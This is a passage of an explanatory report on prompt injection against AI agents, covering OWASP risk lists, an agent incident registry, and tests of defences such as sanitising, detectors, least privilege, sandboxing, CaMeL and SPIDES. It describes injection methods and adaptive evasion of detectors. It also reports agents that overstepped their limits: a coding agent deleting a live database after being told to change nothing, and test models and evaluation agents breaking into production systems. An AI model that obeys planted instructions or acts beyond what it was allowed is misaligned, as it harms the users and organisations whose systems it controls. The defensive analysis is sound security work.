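European law may reduce this gap for some flaws. Since 11 September 2026, the EU's Cyber Resilience Act has required manufacturers to report actively exploited vulnerabilities within 24 hours. Constantin notes that the Act covers products rather than how a company deploys an agent. If the wholesaler gives its assistant too many permissions, an attack that exploits them may still leave no public record.

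Sorting incidents by their consequences can also hide prompt injection. If a planted email makes the wholesaler's assistant send out customer records, one person might file the case under prompt injection and another under disclosure of sensitive information. The Cline attack could count as prompt injection, excessive agency or a supply-chain attack.

Of the 100 advisories that Shifat and colleagues sampled, 18 involved prompt injection, and 13 of those also fell under improper output handling or excessive agency. If each advisory could have only one category, and the annotators had chosen another category for those 13, the count for prompt injection would have dropped to five.

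OWASP's classifiers may have had the same problem, although the sample is small and covers only open-source software. Automatic classification also adds uncertainty. MIT's *AI Incident Tracker June 2026 Update* (2026) describes a pilot study of how well language models match experts at classifying incidents, but the study used ten reports, far too few to validate the classification of thousands.

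Attackers may also have less need for prompt injection while easier methods work. The GreyNoise traffic fits this explanation, since someone who finds an open server does not have to manipulate a model. If this explanation is right, the count of prompt injection incidents could rise as companies fix the classic flaws, even if models become no easier to manipulate.

Of these explanations, the bias towards code flaws and the sorting by consequence have the most direct evidence. Good defences may contribute, but the incident count cannot show that they do.

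Misinformation shows the opposite gap, which supports the view that the vote and the incidents measure different things. Mend.io, another security company, argues that practitioners think mainly about attackers, whereas misinformation causes harm without one. For example, a model that reports a nonexistent vulnerability can lead another agent to change working code, even though no one has attacked the system. Such a failure belongs in a database of AI harm, but a security specialist may not think of it when voting on threats.

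### OWASP's list for agentic applications

OWASP published a separate list for agents in December 2025. More than 100 researchers, practitioners and companies contributed to it, according to the OWASP GenAI Security Project (2025). Its reviewers included people from the US standards institute NIST, the European Commission and the Alan Turing Institute. The list for language-model applications treats the model as one component of a program, while the agent list treats it as an actor with tools and memory.

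The descriptions below follow Microsoft's *Addressing the OWASP Top 10 Risks in Agentic AI with Microsoft Copilot Studio*. OWASP does not divide the entries into classic, AI-specific and combined attacks, and several could fit more than one group.

| Entry | What happens | Main type |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Agent goal hijack | Planted instructions or poisoned content redirect the agent | AI-specific |
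| 2. Tool misuse and exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool in an unsafe way | Combined |
| 3. Identity and privilege abuse | Someone exploits inherited credentials or delegated rights | Classic, or combined if a manipulated model uses the rights |
| 4. Agentic supply chain vulnerabilities | An attacker tampers with a tool, plugin, registry or update | Classic, except for hostile text aimed at the model |
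| 5. Unexpected code execution | Code that the agent writes or calls runs where it should not | Combined |
| 6. Memory and context poisoning | False stored content affects later decisions | AI-specific |
| 7. Insecure inter-agent communication | An attacker forges, intercepts or changes messages between agents | Classic |
| 8. Cascading failures | One fault spreads through other agents and systems | Depends on the first fault; may involve no attacker |
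| 9. Human–agent trust exploitation | A user trusts the agent too much and approves something unsafe | Combined |
| 10. Rogue agents | An agent acts harmfully outside its intended role | AI-specific; may involve no attacker |

Only goal hijack and memory poisoning are always attacks on how a model interprets text. In most other entries, the harm also depends on permissions, authentication or the handling of code. Kumar and colleagues matched 451 records to the list and found that 350 (78%) fitted more than one entry. The count for any single entry is therefore a poor guide to which risk is greatest.

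### The Agent Incident Registry

Kumar and colleagues designed their registry to avoid some of these problems. They record separately how an event began, whether the agent acted, how the event became public and whether anyone suffered harm. They searched 17 kinds of source, including vulnerability databases, company disclosures, press reports and court records, and found 602 candidates. Merging duplicates left 487 records of events disclosed between 2022 and 5 September 2026. Each record has a retrievable source and a supporting quotation.

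The registry counts harm as real only if a real party suffered a consequence. EchoLeak, the Microsoft 365 Copilot attack, does not qualify because nobody documented harm to a customer. One case that qualifies is from July 2025, when a coding agent on the development platform Replit reportedly deleted a live database after repeated instructions to change nothing.

The right-hand columns below cover only generative systems in which the agent itself acted. They leave out self-driving vehicles, other physical systems, and cases where a person acted on a model's answer.

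| How the event became public | All records | With real harm | Generative agents that acted | With real harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempt in the wild | 110 | 92 | 56 | 44 |
| Failure without an adversary | 92 | 87 | 38 | 34 |
| Responsible disclosure of a flaw | 199 | 2 | 164 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 | 78 | 1 |
| Total | 487 | 184 | 336 | 81 |

Of the 81 harmful cases involving generative agents, 34 (42%) had no attacker. At most 47 could therefore be prompt injections, and the real number is probably well below that, because the registry also covers malicious components, conventional vulnerabilities and people who misuse agents.

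Testing can also miss the cases without an attacker. Kumar and colleagues compared the registry with InjecAgent, a benchmark of 1,054 planted-instruction attacks. Every InjecAgent case has an attacker, so an agent could pass them all and still delete a database by mistake.

The registry can't be used to estimate how often agents fail, because it contains only public reports and doesn't count the agents that ran without trouble. The share of records with real harm also depends heavily on who publishes. The largest single source, Rehberger's site Embrace The Red, supplied 75 of the 336 records on generative agents, and none of those 75 involved real harm. Without that site, the share rises from 24% to 31%, and without the ten largest sources it reaches 40%.

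The same problem affects comparisons within the registry. Real harm occurred in 54% of the records on fully autonomous agents but only 8% of those on assistants. This gap is weak evidence that autonomy makes agents much more dangerous, because most of the assistant records are researchers' disclosures and demonstrations, which rarely involve harm. When Kumar and colleagues adjusted the full catalogue for how events became public, the shares were 45% for fully autonomous agents and 42% for assistants. Some of the groups behind that adjustment contain only one or two records, so the adjusted figures do not show that autonomy is harmless either.

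The registry also cannot test OWASP's claim about strong defences. In 390 of the 487 records, the sources do not establish how the safeguards performed, and successful defences seldom make the news. Each record counts equally, whether the attack had one victim or thousands. A second person checked all the labels but could see the first person's decisions. Kumar and colleagues disclose that their employer sells security products for agents.

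### Larger counts and company surveys

A broader definition of an incident can produce a much higher count. *GenAI & Agentic AI Security Incidents*, a public index, has more than 7,000 entries, which include vulnerabilities, research demonstrations and findings from security tests as well as real breaches. It also has one entry for each type of test in garak, a program that scans models for weaknesses. Its total is therefore not a count of attacks.

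Definitions can also change what an incident appears to show. Cross (2026), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Apps Flags Five Attack Classes*, reports that in July 2026 OpenAI's evaluation agents broke into the production systems of Hugging Face, which hosts AI models, and presents this as an example of supply-chain risk. But the agents had found an unknown vulnerability and no human attacker was involved, so "rogue agents" would fit at least as well.

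Surveys give the highest figures. Cross cites an October 2026 survey of 501 American IT and security professionals by IRONSCALES, an email security company. The survey found that most enterprises deploying AI agents had already had a security incident involving one.

With 501 respondents, the random error is at most about four percentage points, but that assumes a representative sample. People who have had trouble with agents may be more willing to answer questions about them. The word "incident" could cover a blocked prompt injection, an email to the wrong colleague or the theft of a customer database. Respondents may not know what caused an incident, especially if their logs are poor. A company that sells protection also has a reason to choose questions that make the problem look widespread.

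Such a survey can show that many security staff have noticed problems with agents, but not the rate of successful attacks or how many of the problems began with prompt injection rather than a stolen password, a bad permission setting or an agent's own mistake.

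## Tests of defences, old and new

Controlled tests can show whether a defence works by comparing the same agent with and without it, which incident counts cannot do. These tests and the published cases suggest that most classic defences still stop the attacks they were made for when those attacks pass through a model. These defences do not stop a manipulated model from misusing permissions that its task requires. Newer designs prevent much of that misuse, but sometimes greatly reduce the useful work the agent can do.

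### What each classic defence covers

The table assumes that developers have set up each defence correctly. A defence contains an attack if the attack still succeeds but does less damage.

| Defence | Stops | Only contains | Misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Input validation | SQL injection, path traversal and SSRF through a tool's parameters | Tool abuse, by limiting the values a manipulated model can pass | Planted instructions in free text; a well-formed request for the wrong record |
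| Output encoding | Scripts and terminal codes in the model's answer | Attacks that start with planted text, by keeping the answer from running as code | False statements in the answer; harmful tool calls |
| Authentication | Strangers calling an open tool server; forged requests to a local interface | Session hijacking, if logins expire quickly | Instructions in content that a logged-in agent reads |
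| Least privilege | Actions outside the agent's rights | Prompt injection and poisoned memory | Misuse of rights that the task needs |
| Sandboxing | Access to files and programs outside the sandbox | Malicious code that the agent runs | Permitted tool calls with harmful values; flaws in the sandbox itself |
| Network limits | Connections to unlisted addresses | A hijacked agent | Leaks through a listed service or the mail tool |
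| Logging | Nothing by itself | Any recorded attack, if someone responds in time | Harmful actions that look normal |
| Human approval | Harmful actions that the reviewer recognises | Long attacks, if the reviewer notices a later step | Actions that people approve out of habit or on false information |

### Checking text on the way in and out

Input validation works on a tool's parameters because, unlike an email, they have a known format. The wholesaler's database tool can reject a customer number that contains letters, whether it came from a person or a model.

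Choi and colleagues tested a form of classic sanitising against data injection, in which planted text imitates trusted fields such as a sender's name. They removed quotation marks, brackets and similar characters from untrusted text in JSON. The attack success rate fell from 31.3–43.3% to 0–3.0%. But the share of ordinary questions the models answered correctly also fell, from 81.2–84.8% to 67.9–72.3%, because legitimate content such as URLs and file paths needs some of those characters.

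Adding an unpredictable code to each genuine field name, much like the token that prevents cross-site request forgery, worked about as well on JSON and usually reduced accuracy less. In a full agent, it reduced the success rate of data injections only from 49.1% to 28.7%. For example, an attacker could still add a fake transaction to a list, and the agent would include it in the total.

Developers can filter the model's answer for secrets as well as encoding it. *Evaluation of Prompt Injection Defenses in Large Language Models*, a 2026 paper, tested such filters against automated attackers that adapted over 500-round campaigns. Output filtering leaked nothing in 15,000 attacks. Every defence that relied on the model eventually failed, although the strongest lasted 247 to 277 rounds. Developers have to specify what a filter looks for, so the result probably applies better to a password than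 to customer records that a model could summarise.

### Detectors

A detector is a model that reads incoming text and flags likely injections. *BrowseSafe++* tested detectors on 9,175 pairs of web pages that were identical except for an injection in one of them. On the HTML versions, GPT-6 Astra missed about 3.5% of the attacks but wrongly flagged 14.3% of the harmless pages. At that rate, an agent reading ten harmless pages would encounter at least one false alarm about 79% of the time, if the mistakes were independent. Claude Opus 5.5 flagged 4.0% of the harmless pages but missed about a fifth of the attacks.

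A much smaller detector that the team trained for this task missed about 2% and wrongly flagged 1.35%. Its training pages came from the same collection as the test pages, so it may do worse on unfamiliar attacks.

A model can also follow an injection that it is able to recognise. In 74.15% of the cases where a model followed an injection during a task, the same model flagged the attack when the researchers asked it separately. A separate check could therefore have blocked many of these attacks, but it would also have raised false alarms.

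Detectors do much worse when attackers adapt to them. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) cites a study in which adaptive attackers bypassed each of eight defences more than half the time. *Adaptive Evaluation of Out-of-Band Defenses Against Prompt Injection in LLM Agents* (Narisetty, Kore and colleagues, 2026) describes a later study of twelve defences, including detectors and specially trained models. The attack success rates originally reported for most of these defences were near zero, but adaptive attackers raised most of them above 90%.

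An unfamiliar kind of attack can get past a detector even when the attacker has not adapted it to that detector. Choi and colleagues found that Llama Prompt Guard 2, a widely available detector, caught 326 of 935 ordinary injections and none of 108 data injections.

### Limiting what the agent can do

Least privilege can work even when nobody recognises an attack. *Lessons from Penetration Tests on Large-Scale Agent Systems* (2026) reports on two systems whose agents could run any code with excessive privileges, read the whole file system and connect to outside addresses. It recommends limiting an agent's rights to those needed for the current task, because a fixed role such as "sales assistant" grants far more than any single request needs.

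Progent, a system from 2025, works this way. It checks each tool call against rules for the task. A language model writes these rules and can update them while the agent works. Narisetty and colleagues tested Progent on part of AgentDojo with a small open model, Qwen2.5-7B. The attack success rate fell from 25.8% to 4.2%, but the share of user tasks completed under attack also fell, from 45.2% to 27.1%.

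The team then disguised the harmful action as an authorised step so that the model writing the rules would permit it. This attack succeeded only 2.6% of the time. The result is encouraging but weak evidence for the defence, because the milder wording may also have made the agent less likely to obey. The researchers tried only one adaptive attack, and their company, LaunchSafe, builds security tools on this kind of defence.

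A sandbox limits which files, programs and network connections the code inside it can use. According to *Toward Securing AI Agents Like Operating Systems* (2026), a sandbox works only if every relevant effect has to pass through its controls. A configuration mistake can break that condition. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026) describes test machines at Anthropic that staff had mistakenly left connected to the internet. Models that were supposed to be isolated then compromised the production systems of three organisations.

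Even a sound sandbox does not check business rules. *Before the Tool Call* (2026) notes that sandboxes do not enforce spending limits or lists of permitted recipients, and do not stop a call that looks normal but contains malicious values. The wholesaler's assistant could send the wrong price list without leaving its sandbox.

Network limits work against direct leaks. In *Silent Egress* (2026), injected instructions made an undefended agent send data out in every run. A stricter system prompt reduced this to two-thirds of runs, while a list of permitted domains blocked every attempt. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (2026) recommends blocking all outgoing connections except those to named destinations. Such a rule would not protect the wholesaler's mail tool, because messages to Harbour Foods and to a stranger leave through the same mail server. EchoLeak got past a list of permitted domains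 by using an approved Microsoft service.

### Logs and approvals

Software can use logs to stop an attack in progress. *The Balkanization of Execution-Security Research for AI Coding Agents* (2026) describes Agent-Sentry, which learns normal patterns of action from earlier runs and flags departures from them. On two benchmarks, it stopped 94.3% of injections that would otherwise have succeeded and let 95.1% of harmless runs through. Because it blocks the other 4.9% of harmless runs, most of the runs it blocks will be harmless if attacks are rare.

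Many developers don't keep such logs. Wu, Wermke and colleagues (2026), in *From Delegation to Action Approval*, surveyed 203 users of coding agents. Only 20% reported logging or auditing the agent's actions, while 63% reported using approval before risky actions. However, 64% of all respondents often approved at least one type of action without looking closely, as did 61% of those who carefully reviewed most or all of the agent's code.

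Developers who knew of a security or privacy problem involving agents were more likely to say they often approved actions without close review (70%, compared with 43% of other developers). The survey relies on volunteers' accounts of their own habits, so it does not show how many harmful actions they let through.

Users approve actions carelessly partly because they receive so many requests. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and found that user review contributed to 105. In 80 of these, the user had approved actions automatically. In 31, the request did not explain what the action would do, as when a user approves a script without seeing its contents.

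An attentive user may also receive false information. Choi and colleagues found that Claude's browser extension asked permission to click without identifying the button. Coding agents explained their actions by repeating the false data that had misled the model.

### Fixing the plan and tracking the data

Nobody can guarantee that a model will keep instructions and data apart, so newer designs enforce the separation in ordinary code around the model. The best-known example, CaMeL (Debenedetti and colleagues, 2025), uses two models. The planner receives only trusted information, such as the user's request and the tool descriptions, and writes a short program for the task. The quarantined model processes untrusted text but cannot call tools. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (2026) calls the resulting property control-flow integrity, meaning that the agent follows a plan based only on trusted information.

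With a design like CaMeL, the office assistant would handle Ines's request about the Harbour Foods offer as follows:

1. Before anyone opens the email, the planner writes the program. It searches the mailbox, asks whether the message answers the offer, looks up Harbour Foods in the database, and sends the terms to the address stored there.
2. Ordinary code runs the search and gives the email to the quarantined model, which may answer only yes or no.
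3. The email also contains an instruction to send the whole customer list to a stranger. This may confuse the quarantined model, but the model has no tools and the program has no step that sends the list.
4. The code labels each value with its source. The recipient's address has the label "customer database", which the wholesaler's policy accepts, so the message goes out.

The labels matter more if Ines asks the assistant to send the terms to whatever address is in the reply. She still sets the plan, but an outsider now chooses the recipient. The label shows that the address came from an outside email, so the code can block the message or prompt Ines to confirm the address.

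Choi and colleagues tested how much protection the labels add to CaMeL's fixed plan. With the fixed plan but no tracking, CaMeL let through 25.0% of data injections. Normal tracking reduced this only to 23.1%, because a programming error dropped the labels when the quarantined model extracted a value. A strict version stopped all the injections.

Strict tracking also follows indirect influence. In Ines's original request, the email determines whether the assistant sends anything, even though it doesn't supply the address. A strict policy can therefore treat the whole sending step as untrusted and block it, even though Ines asked for it.

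Web pages are harder to label than emails because one page can mix a shop's prices, a stranger's review and the customer's card details. *SPIDES* (Zverev, Kim and colleagues, 2026) has website operators label each part of a page. The agent at first sees placeholders instead of reviews and private data. It can reveal a review, but it then needs the user's approval for any action that might use the user's account on a trusted site.

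The team tested SPIDES on 28 simulated websites with 56 harmless tasks and 56 attacks. They assumed the worst case, in which the attacker controls whatever a model produces after it has read untrusted text. No attack succeeded, and agents using five different models completed 67.1–86.1% of the harmless tasks. The agents needed an average of 1.84 approvals per completed task. The test assumed that the user always recognises an unsafe request, which Wu and colleagues' findings make doubtful.

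### How much useful work is lost

Critics argue that these designs remove the flexibility that makes agents useful, while Zverev and colleagues conclude that browser agents can keep most of it. The measurements vary widely. Bracketed figures in the table are for the same agent without the defence, where the studies allow that comparison.

| Test | Defence | Attacks that succeeded | Tasks completed |
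|---|---|---|---|
| CaMeL's original test, as Narisetty and colleagues report it | CaMeL | 0% | 77% (84%) |
| Choi and colleagues, data injection | CaMeL, strict | 0% (49.1%) | 36.5% (86.5%) |
| Choi and colleagues, data injection | Progent | 22.2% (49.1%) | 81.4% (86.5%) |
| Narisetty and colleagues, small model | Progent | 4.2% (25.8%) | 27.1% (45.2%) |
| Chang and colleagues, 40 rewritten attacks | CaMeL | 2.5% (17.5%) | 27.5% |
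| Chang and colleagues, 40 rewritten attacks | PromptArmor | 7.5% (17.5%) | 90% |
| Zverev and colleagues, simulated websites | SPIDES, with approvals | 0% | 67.1–86.1% |

The range comes partly from the strictness of the policy and partly from the model. Progent reduced useful work by about 5 percentage points with GPT-5.2 and by 18 with the small model, which also had to write the rules. The two tests also measured useful work differently, because only Narisetty and colleagues counted tasks completed under attack.

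PromptArmor, which uses a language model to find and remove injected instructions, looks like the best compromise in the table. It let through three of 40 attacks (7.5%), compared with one (2.5%) for CaMeL. But nobody had adapted the attacks to PromptArmor, and adaptive attackers have defeated similar defences, so its rate is likely to rise more than CaMeL's when attackers adapt.

The type of task probably matters most. *Kaer* (2026) points out that a plan fixed in advance has to allow for every course the task might take. That is manageable for the office, banking and travel tasks in AgentDojo. *CaMeLs Can Use Computers Too* (2026) found that CaMeL's plans for those tasks averaged 4.9 tool calls and 3.7 branches, while CaMeL's plans for operating a computer through the screen averaged 41.1 calls and 39.7 branches.

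*Kaer* lets the agent revise its plan when a step fails. Untrusted agents can report a failure only by choosing from a fixed list of causes, and the system rejects any new plan that breaks its policies unless the user authorises it. This restores some flexibility without letting untrusted agents write the new plan.

This drawback therefore seems acceptable for an assistant with a few predictable jobs, such as the wholesaler's. It is much harder to justify for an agent that must read unfamiliar material to decide what to do next. Narisetty and colleagues call such tasks the deepest open problem for this approach. The usual solution is to ask the user, which brings back the weaknesses of human approval.

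### What source tracking does not cover

Source tracking also works only if the sources labelled as trusted are trustworthy. Chang and colleagues point out that an insider, or an attacker who has compromised a trusted source, can plant an instruction that carries a trusted label. To catch such an instruction, the system has to judge its content as well as its source.

Memory can change a label in the same way. In the attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot, for example, a rule from an untrusted document entered the assistant's memory and reappeared in later conversations. Source tracking may treat that memory as trusted.

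Labels can also disappear within a single session. *Tracking Capabilities for Safer Agents* (2026) warns that CaMeL's labels are lost once a value enters a model's conversation, for example through a summary. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* shows that a system of several agents can lack control-flow integrity even when each agent has it.

These designs mainly protect actions. A poisoned report can still lead the assistant to give Ines a false summary, and she may act on it herself. CaMeL's developers state that it does not aim to prevent such harm. They also showed that private data can leak through side channels, which are indirect signs such as whether the program stops with an error.

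### What OpenClaw users recommend

Akhond and colleagues collected advice from Reddit discussions of security problems with OpenClaw. They found 543 suggestions in 315 comments and sorted them into seven groups:

| Recommendation | Share of suggestions |
|---|---|
| Access control and least privilege | 27% |
| Isolation and containment | 17% |
| Monitoring, auditing and runtime defence | 14% |
| Checks on skills, plugins and other suppliers | 12% |
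| Management of passwords and other secrets | 10% |
| Human oversight and approval | 10% |
| Network restrictions | 10% |

One commenter recommended giving the agent its own GitHub token that only lets it propose code changes. Another advised running it in a container with read-only permissions. Both measures limit the damage from a manipulated model without having to detect the manipulation, which fits the results of the controlled tests. Akhond and colleagues counted how often people made each suggestion but did not test any, so the percentages are not evidence that the advice works.
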